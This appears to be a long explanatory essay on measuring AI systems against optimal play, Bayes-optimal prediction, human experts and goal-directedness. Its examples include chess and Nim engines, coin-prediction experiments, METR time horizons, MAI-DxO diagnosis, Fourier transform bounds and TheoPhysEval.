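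In *Chess AI* (2021), Maharaj, Polson and Turk tested Stockfish 14 and Leela on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous problem with a forced mate in 15 moves. Stockfish found the mate in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding it, and 92.5% of those positions followed from a single wrong first move. When they gave Leela the right first move, it found the mate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million.

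Both engines have the same goal, so the goal alone can't explain why one missed the mate and the other found it. The difference comes from how they search. Leela mostly searches moves that its network initially rates highly, and the solution to this puzzle includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the whole mate is visible.

Programs that learn by playing themselves can also fail at games with very simple solutions. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To play perfectly, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of ones in each column. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the only winning move is to remove the whole heap of nine.

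Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. With five heaps, the network could tell won positions from lost ones about 90% of the time. With six heaps this fell to a little over 60%, and with seven it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The seven-heap program's rating still rose for about 420 rounds of training, because it was getting better at beating its earlier versions, which couldn't evaluate the positions either.

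Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which plays perfectly in any position that can arise. A champion can misplay many positions, as long as it can keep the game from reaching them.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares a program's moves in Chomp with perfect play. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a 10 × 11 board, a standard AlphaZero-style program chose a winning move only 47% of the time when it had one. After extra training on a perfect solver's choices, it played 60 games against itself without a mistake. From randomly generated positions, however, it found a winning move in only 29 out of 35.

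Kong and colleagues also tested Connect Four, which has a perfect solver. The standard program's moves matched the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, and none of its 60 games was perfect. The solver gives faster wins a higher score, so some of the moves that didn't match may have been slower wins, which would count as correct in the tablebase studies. All of these were small research programs, so their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest engines.

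### Errors when nobody knows the right answer

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, but contradictions between an engine's evaluations can still reveal some errors. If a player has only one legal move, for example, the position should have the same value before and after it. Fluri and colleagues tested this on Leela, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Among 400,000 positions from real games, Leela's evaluations before and after the forced move differed by more than 0.1 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%.

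In each of these cases, at least one of the evaluations must be wrong, though the engine might still choose a good move. The test also misses any error that Leela makes consistently. Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Matches between engines can also prove that mistakes exist. When two engines play an opening twice, swapping sides, a perfect player gets at least half the points, whichever side the opening favours. Stockfish 18 and 19 each lost some pairs to the other, so both still make mistakes that change the result, at least at the speed of the test.

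General language models are much weaker at chess. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) estimated ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. These ratings are on the scale that Lichess uses for fast games, where the median grandmaster has 2730. The paper's own model, QUEEN, which combines a small language model with one of Leela's networks, reached 2697.

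Each model played only 32 games, so the 130-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol could easily be due to chance. The team didn't test the newest general models.

Bhaskar and colleagues also measured errors, counting a move as a mistake if, by Stockfish's evaluation, it reduced the expected win rate by at least 10%. In 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's chosen move was a mistake 2.9% of the time, Gemini's 11.0% and GPT-5.6-Sol's 13.2%. These rates aren't comparable with the tablebase results, because the positions, the definition of a mistake and the method of evaluating moves are all different.

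### From error rates to predictions

A rating gap predicts results against opponents from the same pool. An error rate measures how often a player chooses a move worse than the best one available, in a particular set of positions and with a particular amount of time or search.

A rough calculation connects ratings to error rates. Suppose a player makes 40 decisions per game against a perfect opponent, each with the same chance of a blunder, and any blunder turns a draw into a loss. With a blunder rate of 1%, the player loses about a third of the games and is rated 120 points below perfect play. At 0.1% the gap is 14 points, and at 0.01% it is 1.4. Near perfect play, even a tenfold drop in the error rate hardly changes the rating, so the error rate is a better measure of how far a player is from perfect.

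A low error rate, like low regret, helps predict exact moves only where few moves are good. If a position has 20 legal moves and a blunder potential of 0.2, 16 moves keep the result, and the tablebase result gives no reason to expect one of them over another.

Anderson and colleagues found that positions where only one move keeps the result are common in real games. These positions have the highest blunder potential for their number of legal moves, so human players are most likely to go wrong in them.

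## Distance from the Bayes-optimal prediction

Language models and many other AI systems output a probability for each thing that could come next. These probabilities can be wrong by different amounts, whereas a chess engine's move either preserves the result under perfect play or doesn't. The standard of comparison for probabilities is the *Bayes-optimal predictor*, which has the lowest expected loss given a stated prior over what generates the data.

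This predictor first uses the data so far to update the probability of each possible source θ. It then averages the sources' own forecasts, weighted by those probabilities:

B(x) = Σ p(θ | data) · P_θ(x)

If the source really does come from the prior, B gives the correct probabilities for the next outcome. Another model M then has an expected log loss of −Σ B(x) ln M(x), while the Bayes-optimal predictor has −Σ B(x) ln B(x). The difference is

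excess log loss = Σ B(x) · ln(B(x) / M(x))

This is the *KL divergence* between the two forecasts, the extra expected log loss from using one probability distribution when another is the true one. It is never negative and is zero only if M matches B exactly. Over a series of forecasts, these expected extra losses add up.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its first three tosses are all heads. With this uniform prior, the optimal forecast of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), or 0.8. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an excess log loss of

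0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044 nats

The model could still do better than the Bayes-optimal predictor on this coin. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the model's expected loss is 0.037 nats lower. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest loss only on average over all the coins the prior allows.

The optimal forecast also changes with the prior. Many priors work like imaginary tosses added to the real ones. If the prior adds *a* heads and *b* tails, the forecast probability of heads is (heads + *a*)/(tosses + *a* + *b*). The uniform prior adds one head and one tail.

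| Prior over the coin's chance of heads | Optimal forecast after three heads | Excess log loss of a model that gives 0.9 (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.80 | 0.044 |
| Either 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.79 | 0.052 |
| 1/2 imaginary head, 1/2 imaginary tail | 0.875 | 0.003 |
| 3/8 imaginary head, 3/8 imaginary tail | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 imaginary head, 5 imaginary tails | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The same forecast can be optimal under one prior and very poor under another, so a model's distance from the optimum is undefined until someone states the prior. Matching one optimal forecast is weak evidence that a model is optimal, because almost any forecast is optimal under some prior. A pattern of forecasts is much harder to match. For example, the prior that makes 0.9 the optimal probability of heads after three heads also requires 0.92 if the fourth toss is heads and 0.71 if it is tails.

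Even the Bayes-optimal predictor has some regret, which is its extra loss compared with someone who knows the coin's bias. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the prior gives the true source a probability of w, the total regret is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. For a coin that is equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, this limit is 0.69 nats. Distance from the Bayes-optimal prediction leaves out the loss from having to learn the bias and counts only the avoidable loss.

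### Why training on many tasks leads towards the optimum

Suppose a training program repeatedly draws a coin from the uniform prior, tosses it 20 times, and adjusts a neural network to reduce its log loss on each toss. The network's input does not include the coin's bias. Across training, when the first three tosses are heads, the fourth lands heads 80% of the time, so a forecast of 0.8 gives the lowest training loss on that toss. The same reasoning applies to every other sequence of tosses. The network that minimises the expected training loss is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor, although nobody programmed it to apply Bayes' rule.

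Genewein and colleagues list two conditions for a network to learn the optimal forecasts. Some setting of its weights must produce them, and training must find that setting. They also prove that a network without memory generally can't produce these forecasts, whatever its size. On the fourth toss, such a network must give the same forecast whatever the first three tosses were. With the uniform prior, its best choice is 0.5, and after three heads its expected log loss is 0.193 nats above the optimum.

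The prior here comes from the training tasks. A network trained on only a few coins may memorise them instead of generalising to all coins, a possibility that Wurgaft and colleagues studied.

### Networks compared with an exact optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting a coin of unknown bias, and four were two-armed bandit problems. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

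For the prediction tasks, the researchers added up the KL divergence over the 20 steps and averaged it over 500 episodes. In the bandit problems, several policies can be equally good, so they compared rewards instead. In both, they found the trained networks' behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimum. Networks that could see only the last few steps did much worse.

Anyone who knows the training tasks can therefore predict such a network's output by calculating the best answer, without looking inside the network. The match in behaviour reveals less about the internals. An optimal coin predictor needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads should leave it in the same state. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks stored more than this and represented some of these histories differently, even though the best forecast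 was the same.

Genewein and colleagues tried a harder problem, in which the coin's bias changes at unannounced moments during a sequence of 256 tosses. Under one rule, there is a 50% chance of a change halfway through, then a 50% chance of another halfway through each part, and so on. Under a second rule, a change can come at any time. For both rules, exact algorithms can compute the optimal forecast.

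Under the second rule, every type of network matched the optimum almost exactly in all ten training runs. Under the halving rule, the best run of each type was close to optimal, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error. The predictions of networks trained on 256 tosses got further from the optimum as the researchers lengthened the test sequences to 4,096 tosses.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured this gap for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one test, they trained one transformer on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias, then tested both on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Knowing that the bias is one of those two values should save 2.290 bits over 256 tosses (one bit is 0.69 nats), and the first transformer saved 2.293 bits.

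Their other sources produce sequences of symbols with a hidden regularity. In some, each symbol stands for a pair of values that change independently of each other. A predictor that uses this independence has far less to learn. The mapping from symbols to pairs either stays the same throughout training or changes with every sequence, in which case the network has to infer it anew for each one. Another test uses three kinds of source and doesn't indicate which one produced each sequence. The table gives the excess loss per symbol, with two figures where there were two training runs.

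| Source | Two-layer transformers | Larger transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with a fixed code, largest gap | 0.124 bits | 0.044 and 0.049 bits |
| Pairs with a changing code, after 1,024 symbols | 0.105 and 0.096 bits | 0.0024 and 0.0019 bits |
| Three kinds of source, after four symbols | 0.0197 and 0.0190 bits | 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits |

With a changing code, the two-layer networks did no better than a predictor that ignores the pairs. The larger, eight-layer networks did better, but they also trained on more data, so the improvement may not come from size alone.

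Feder and Urbanke then tested whether the optimum also predicts what a transformer does on data unlike its training data. They took a network that had learned the fixed code, then shuffled the symbols, which made its assumption about independent values wrong. They calculated that a Bayes-optimal predictor with the original prior would keep losing about 2.237 bits per symbol however much data it saw. After 1,024 symbols, that predictor was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309.

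This is a useful exception to the rule that predicting a system from its objective works worst when the system fails. The transformer's forecasts were very poor for the new data, but they were close to the best forecasts for the data it had trained on, so one could predict the failure from the training objective. However, this kind of prediction requires knowing the training distribution exactly. These sources had at most 64 symbols, and the largest transformer had 26 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

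### Tests when nobody can compute the optimum

Researchers who don't know the best forecast can still look for patterns that no Bayes-optimal predictor would produce. One test uses the *martingale property*, which requires a model's current forecast to equal the average of its possible later forecasts, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each.

In the coin example with a uniform prior, the forecast after three heads is 0.8. Another head would raise it to 0.833, and a tail would lower it to 0.667. The average, weighted by the forecast probabilities, is 0.8 × 0.833 + 0.2 × 0.667, which equals the current forecast of 0.8. If a model instead gives 0.9 after three heads, 0.95 after a fourth head and 0.7 after a tail, the average is 0.925, so averaging over the possible results of the next toss raises its forecast without any new data.

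*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this test to language models up to GPT-4. The test is for data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses. Each model saw 50 tosses and then generated more, and the researchers checked whether the generated tosses drifted from the original forecast.

Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 generated tosses, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, more of the models drifted outside that range. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test that used text about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

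Long tests are hard to pass, however, because small failures accumulate, as Falck and colleagues point out. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Even networks trained on data from a known prior can fail slightly. *Position* (2025) found that such networks became a little too certain over the first few generated steps and then stabilised.

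Language models also tend to change their forecasts when the same examples appear in a different order, which a Bayesian predictor wouldn't do if order is irrelevant. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) traced this to the part of the network that encodes each token's position. The paper still found the forecasts closer to a Bayesian predictor's than to the raw frequencies in the examples, especially when there were few examples. After three coin tosses that all land heads, the raw frequency of heads is 100%, and using that as the forecast would mean an infinite loss if the next toss were tails.

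A second test is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if things it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran a related check on four fairly small language models. They compared each model's actual log loss with the loss expected if its probabilities were right. With long contexts, the two agreed closely for three of the models. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, was overconfident, but its actual loss was about the same as the others', so a model can be less well calibrated than another and still have about the same log loss.

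The third test is whether related forecasts are consistent. Fluri and colleagues give the example that a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often broke such rules. For example, the models sometimes predicted that a sporting world record would get worse from one year to the next.

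Failing one of these tests proves that something is wrong, but passing them all doesn't show that a model is close to optimal. With the uniform prior, a forecaster who always gives heads a 50% chance passes all three tests but learns nothing from the tosses.

### Why natural text has no known floor

A language model's average log loss on text is the sum of two parts:

average log loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

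The *entropy* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. In the coin experiments, the researchers could calculate the entropy because they chose the source. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind natural text, so a model's measured loss gives only an upper limit on the entropy, and the model's distance from the optimum is unknown.

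The entropy also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor can see. Claude Shannon estimated it in the mid-twentieth century by having people guess the next letter, and thought it levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues found that the models' loss seemed to level off on poems, but on web text it was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters. Their web text results are compatible with a conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, though the decline is very slow.

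Researchers often try to estimate the floor with *scaling laws*, which are curves fitted to the losses of models of different sizes. A simple version is

loss = E + A / N^a

where N is the size of the model and E, A and a are constants chosen to fit the data. The curve levels off at E, so it is tempting to read E as the entropy of text. But E estimates only what models of the same design would reach at unlimited size, with enough data and the same length of context, if the curve kept its shape. A better design or a longer context might go lower.

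The estimate is also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. The improvement halves each time, so the curve levels off at 2.00. If the third loss were 0.03 higher, the curve would level off about 0.11 higher.

Even a large improvement in loss is hard to interpret without knowing the floor, which is the entropy of the data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the average log loss of several models on the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. That drop removed 59% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.3. Pachocki acknowledges that the floor is unknown, and expects small reductions in loss near it to bring large gains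 in ability.

Comparing different companies' models by perplexity is even harder because the score depends on the dataset and on how each model divides text into tokens, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

How close a model is to optimal at predicting text is also different from how close it is to optimal at doing a task. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made this point in reply to Pachocki, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores 137, less than o1. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make it much more capable without changing its loss.

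### Large errors behind a small average

Even where researchers can calculate the optimum, the average gap doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The smaller gaps for the changing code were about 0.0024 bits, or 0.0017 nats. If every forecast of a yes-or-no event had a gap of this size, no probability would be off by more than three percentage points. But the same average could come from a model that is perfect except once in 2,700 forecasts, when it gives a 1% chance to something that should get 99%. Each of those errors has a gap of 4.5 nats, which averages out to about 0.0017 nats over 2,700 forecasts.

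Log loss is also not very sensitive to errors about unlikely outcomes. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a model gives it 1 in 1,000,000. The excess log loss is only 0.006 nats, about an eighth of the excess from giving heads a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8. If the unlikely outcome is a serious accident, underestimating its probability by a factor of 1,000 matters far more than the small error about the coin.

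Fluri and colleagues also rotated or reflected 200,000 chess positions in ways that shouldn't affect the result. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them. A targeted search for such contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

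## Comparison with human experts

For most work, such as diagnosing patients or writing software, nobody can compute the best possible performance, but researchers can still compare a system with people who do the same work. Users can also learn from this comparison what they would gain by using the system instead of the people they rely on now. A hospital can decide whether a program is better than its own doctors without knowing how well an ideal diagnostician would do. The result depends on which people the researchers choose and what conditions those people work under.

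### Percentiles and preferences

A system's percentile is the share of a group that it outscores on the same test. The percentile for a given performance therefore depends on the group. For example, the chess model QUEEN is slightly below the median grandmaster on the Lichess rating scale, but far above the typical player on the site.

Percentiles also stop being informative at the top. If the best of 1,000 candidates answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly, a system that answers 71 and a system that answers all 100 both score higher than every candidate.

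Some work, such as a legal memo, has no answer key. To evaluate a system on such work, researchers can give it and a professional the same assignment, then ask graders which result they prefer without telling them who made each one. The system's score is the share of comparisons it wins.

This score depends on the graders' skill as well as the system's. Suppose the system's work is better in a share q of the comparisons, and graders recognise the better piece 80% of the time. Then

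win rate = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

If graders are right 80% of the time, a system that is better every time wins only 80% of the comparisons. A system that is better 80% of the time would get the same score with perfect graders.

### Scores on the same cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents simulate a medical consultation. Each case began with the patient's initial complaint, and the system had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. The baseline was generalist physicians working on the same cases, with access to reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

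| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The tests that the system ordered would also have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

An earlier version of the study shows how much the baseline matters. In June 2025, King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that MAI-DxO was right on 85.5% of the journal's cases, more than four times the 20% that experienced physicians got right. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had only 21 physicians, all generalists, who couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. In the 2026 study the system was right only 2.3 times as often as the physicians, mainly because the physicians did better. Reference materials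 may not explain all of that improvement, since the two groups of physicians could have differed in other ways.

UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, and that the comparison included neither. The study therefore shows only that, in a simulation, the system correctly diagnosed 47 more of every hundred hard cases than a generalist working alone. A hospital that already sends such patients to specialists would gain less, if it gained at all.

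Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. UA.News reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, at an estimated $8,400 per case. Microsoft's system for coordinating the agents added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case. It improved a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

These figures don't measure how far MAI-DxO is from optimal. If the available tests are enough to identify every disease, the best achievable rate is 100% and the system falls 17% short. If an ideal diagnostician could solve only 85% of the cases, it falls 2% short.

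### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR leaves out failed attempts, which could make a hard task look easier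 than it is. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project. It uses estimates for tasks that have no reliable measured times.

Each system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the task's length, H is the 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is eight hours and b is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

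A time horizon poorly predicts performance on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only the horizon would have predicted a roughly even chance of success on each.

The latest systems are close to the limit of what the test can measure. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The online essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* warns against taking that number literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the human times for them are guesses more often than those for shorter tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

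METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the newest models fail at relatively few of the tasks. When a system completes almost everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its model, which lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

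Most real jobs also lack the clear success criteria of these tasks. When METR judged the agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the agents' performance dropped substantially.

### Human level and the best possible level

As long as people are better than the system, comparing the two gives a lower bound on its regret, just as a comparison with a stronger program would:

regret ≥ human score − system's score

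If experts succeed 80% of the time and the system 60%, its regret is at least 20 percentage points. Once the system outperforms the experts, this lower bound is negative, so the comparison no longer constrains regret.

Human experts can be optimal or far from it. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, while chess grandmasters still blunder in six-piece endgames.

Go professionals turned out to play well short of optimally, despite a tradition of more than two thousand years. Around the start of 2017, Master, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without losing any. Later that year a new version, AlphaGo Zero, beat Master by 89 games to 11. That result implies a gap of about 360 Elo points, though the gap may not carry over to games against people. As far as anyone knows, AlphaGo Zero wasn't perfect either. Professionals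 are therefore at least as far from perfect play as they are from these programs, and nobody has established an upper limit.

Computer scientists can sometimes identify an optimal method by proving that no other method could do better. The discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, is a recent example. Computing it directly from n samples takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half the same way, and combines the results in about n operations. The halving takes log₂ n rounds, so the total is proportional to n log n.

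For decades nobody knew how close the FFT was to optimal. Theorists usually count operations in the *linear circuit model*, where each step multiplies two available values by any constants and adds the results. Ailon (2014), in *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation*, wrote that proving the Fourier transform needs more than a constant multiple of n operations in this model had been an open problem for over 40 years. Morgenstern showed in 1973 that n log n operations are necessary if the constants can't exceed a fixed size, so the FFT was already known to be optimal under that restriction, up to a constant factor.

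In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method that beats the FFT's n log n by a tiny margin. After several improvements by others, Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, reduced the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.997. For a million samples, that would save 0.8% of the work if the constant factors were the same, but the new method's may be far worse in practice. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that the FFT has lost its place as the fastest method only in a "VERY theoretical sense". Someone who compared the FFT with this new record would have thought it almost optimal.

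On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) operations in the linear circuit model, and constructed circuits that come arbitrarily close to this rate of growth. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument for the lower bound in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. A smaller circuit could produce only a grid of weights that is the sum of two simple parts, one with few connections between inputs and outputs and one built from a few combinations of the inputs. The Fourier transform's weights can't be split up in this way. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that both bounds have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof.

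The exponent of the logarithm can therefore fall from 1 to almost ½. Earlier methods had achieved only about 0.6% of that reduction, though the comparison is approximate because they used a somewhat different model of computation. The FFT does more work than necessary by a factor that grows roughly as √(log n). With base-2 logarithms, this square root is about 4.5 for a million samples and 6.3 for a trillion. The actual excess at either length also depends on constant factors, which the result does not determine.

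Experts can also overestimate how far they are from the optimum. The work needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and by 2024 the best known power was about 2.371, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the best possible power was 2. OpenAI has now proved that it is 2.25, so the best human method was about 0.121 above the optimum, roughly a third of the 0.371 those colleagues believed.

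Long experience with a task is weak evidence that people do it well. Around 1956, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers always takes about n² steps, because people had been multiplying for thousands of years and would have found a faster method if one existed. The Conversation's *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers* describes how Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method in 1960. His method needs about 17 times fewer multiplications for thousand-digit numbers. Later methods reduced the number of steps to n log n, and OpenAI improved on that in October 2026. Very few people would have predicted this, according to a summary that Zvi quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*.

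### When a system passes its examiners

Experts often supply the answers as well as the baseline, which is a problem when the system outperforms them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it, for example by moving it from five-dimensional spacetime to four, so that nobody could look up or guess the answer.

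For the human baseline, Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. They ran each agent once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

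With web search, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. The test does not cover choosing which problems are worth solving, and in their experience agents are still poor at that.

Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case. Its one remaining failure was on a problem that asked for the equation behind a given curve. No agent solved that problem, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution relies on a play on the terms in the question.

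If an answer key is wrong on three problems out of 50, a perfect system can score only 94%, and a system that makes the same mistakes as the experts can score higher. Rechecking the disputed answers helps, but it won't uncover a mistake that the system and the experts share. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found broken evaluations when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks. Computer-checked proofs, like those for the Fourier transform, largely avoid the problem because the checker doesn't have to compare them with an expert's solution.

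Faulty solutions also make it harder to predict a system from its objective. Suppose one of the physicists had tried to forecast Astra's answer by assuming it would solve the problem correctly. The assumption would have been right, but the forecast would have been wrong because the physicist's own solution was wrong. Until someone found the error, it would have seemed to be Astra's.

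## How well a goal fits behaviour, and whether the fit improves with capability

How well a system performs a task doesn't determine how well its goal predicts its behaviour. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, which points to the wrong side 40% of the time. It finds the cheese only 60% of the time, but anyone who knows that it wants cheese and what it smelled can predict every move. A second mouse always finds cheese, because three of the four paths in front of it lead there and it picks one of those three at random. Someone who knows that it wants cheese will guess its path correctly only a third of the time.

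Regret measures how well a system performs. *Fit* is how much better a forecaster predicts the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a measure of fit called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

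To get probabilities from a goal, they take, for each level of success an agent could reach, the most random policy that reaches it. Such a policy assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, all these policies have the form

P(action) = exp(β · U(action)) / Σ exp(β · U(each action))

where U is an action's expected utility, given what the agent has observed, and β is the *rationality parameter*. If β is 0, the policy chooses at random. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best action, and if β is negative, it favours the worse ones. The score is

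MEG = log loss of a uniform guess − log loss of the best-fitting policy in this family

In their main example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting policy has β = ln 2, or about 0.69, because exp(β)/exp(−β) is then 4, the ratio of 80% to 20%. Its log loss is 0.50 nats. A uniform guess between the two directions has a log loss of 0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum possible with two actions. Going the right way 80% of the time therefore gives only 28% of the maximum.

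The mouse with the unreliable nose also scores 0.69, because MEG measures each move against what the mouse smelled. The mouse with four paths could score up to ln 4, or 1.39, but scores only ln 4 − ln 3, or 0.29.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents a negative score. The unsigned score suits prediction, because an agent that reliably does the worst thing is as easy to predict as one that reliably does the best.

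Choosing β to fit the agent also makes the score independent of the units of utility. If all the payoffs doubled, the best β would halve and the forecasts would stay the same. With β fixed at 1, doubling the payoffs would reduce the log loss from 0.13 to 0.018 for a mouse that always finds the cheese, even though its behaviour would be the same.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. They started with an optimal agent and made a growing share of its moves random, from 10% to 90%. Its MEG fell towards zero, so on this task the goal fit the agent's behaviour better when the agent was more competent.

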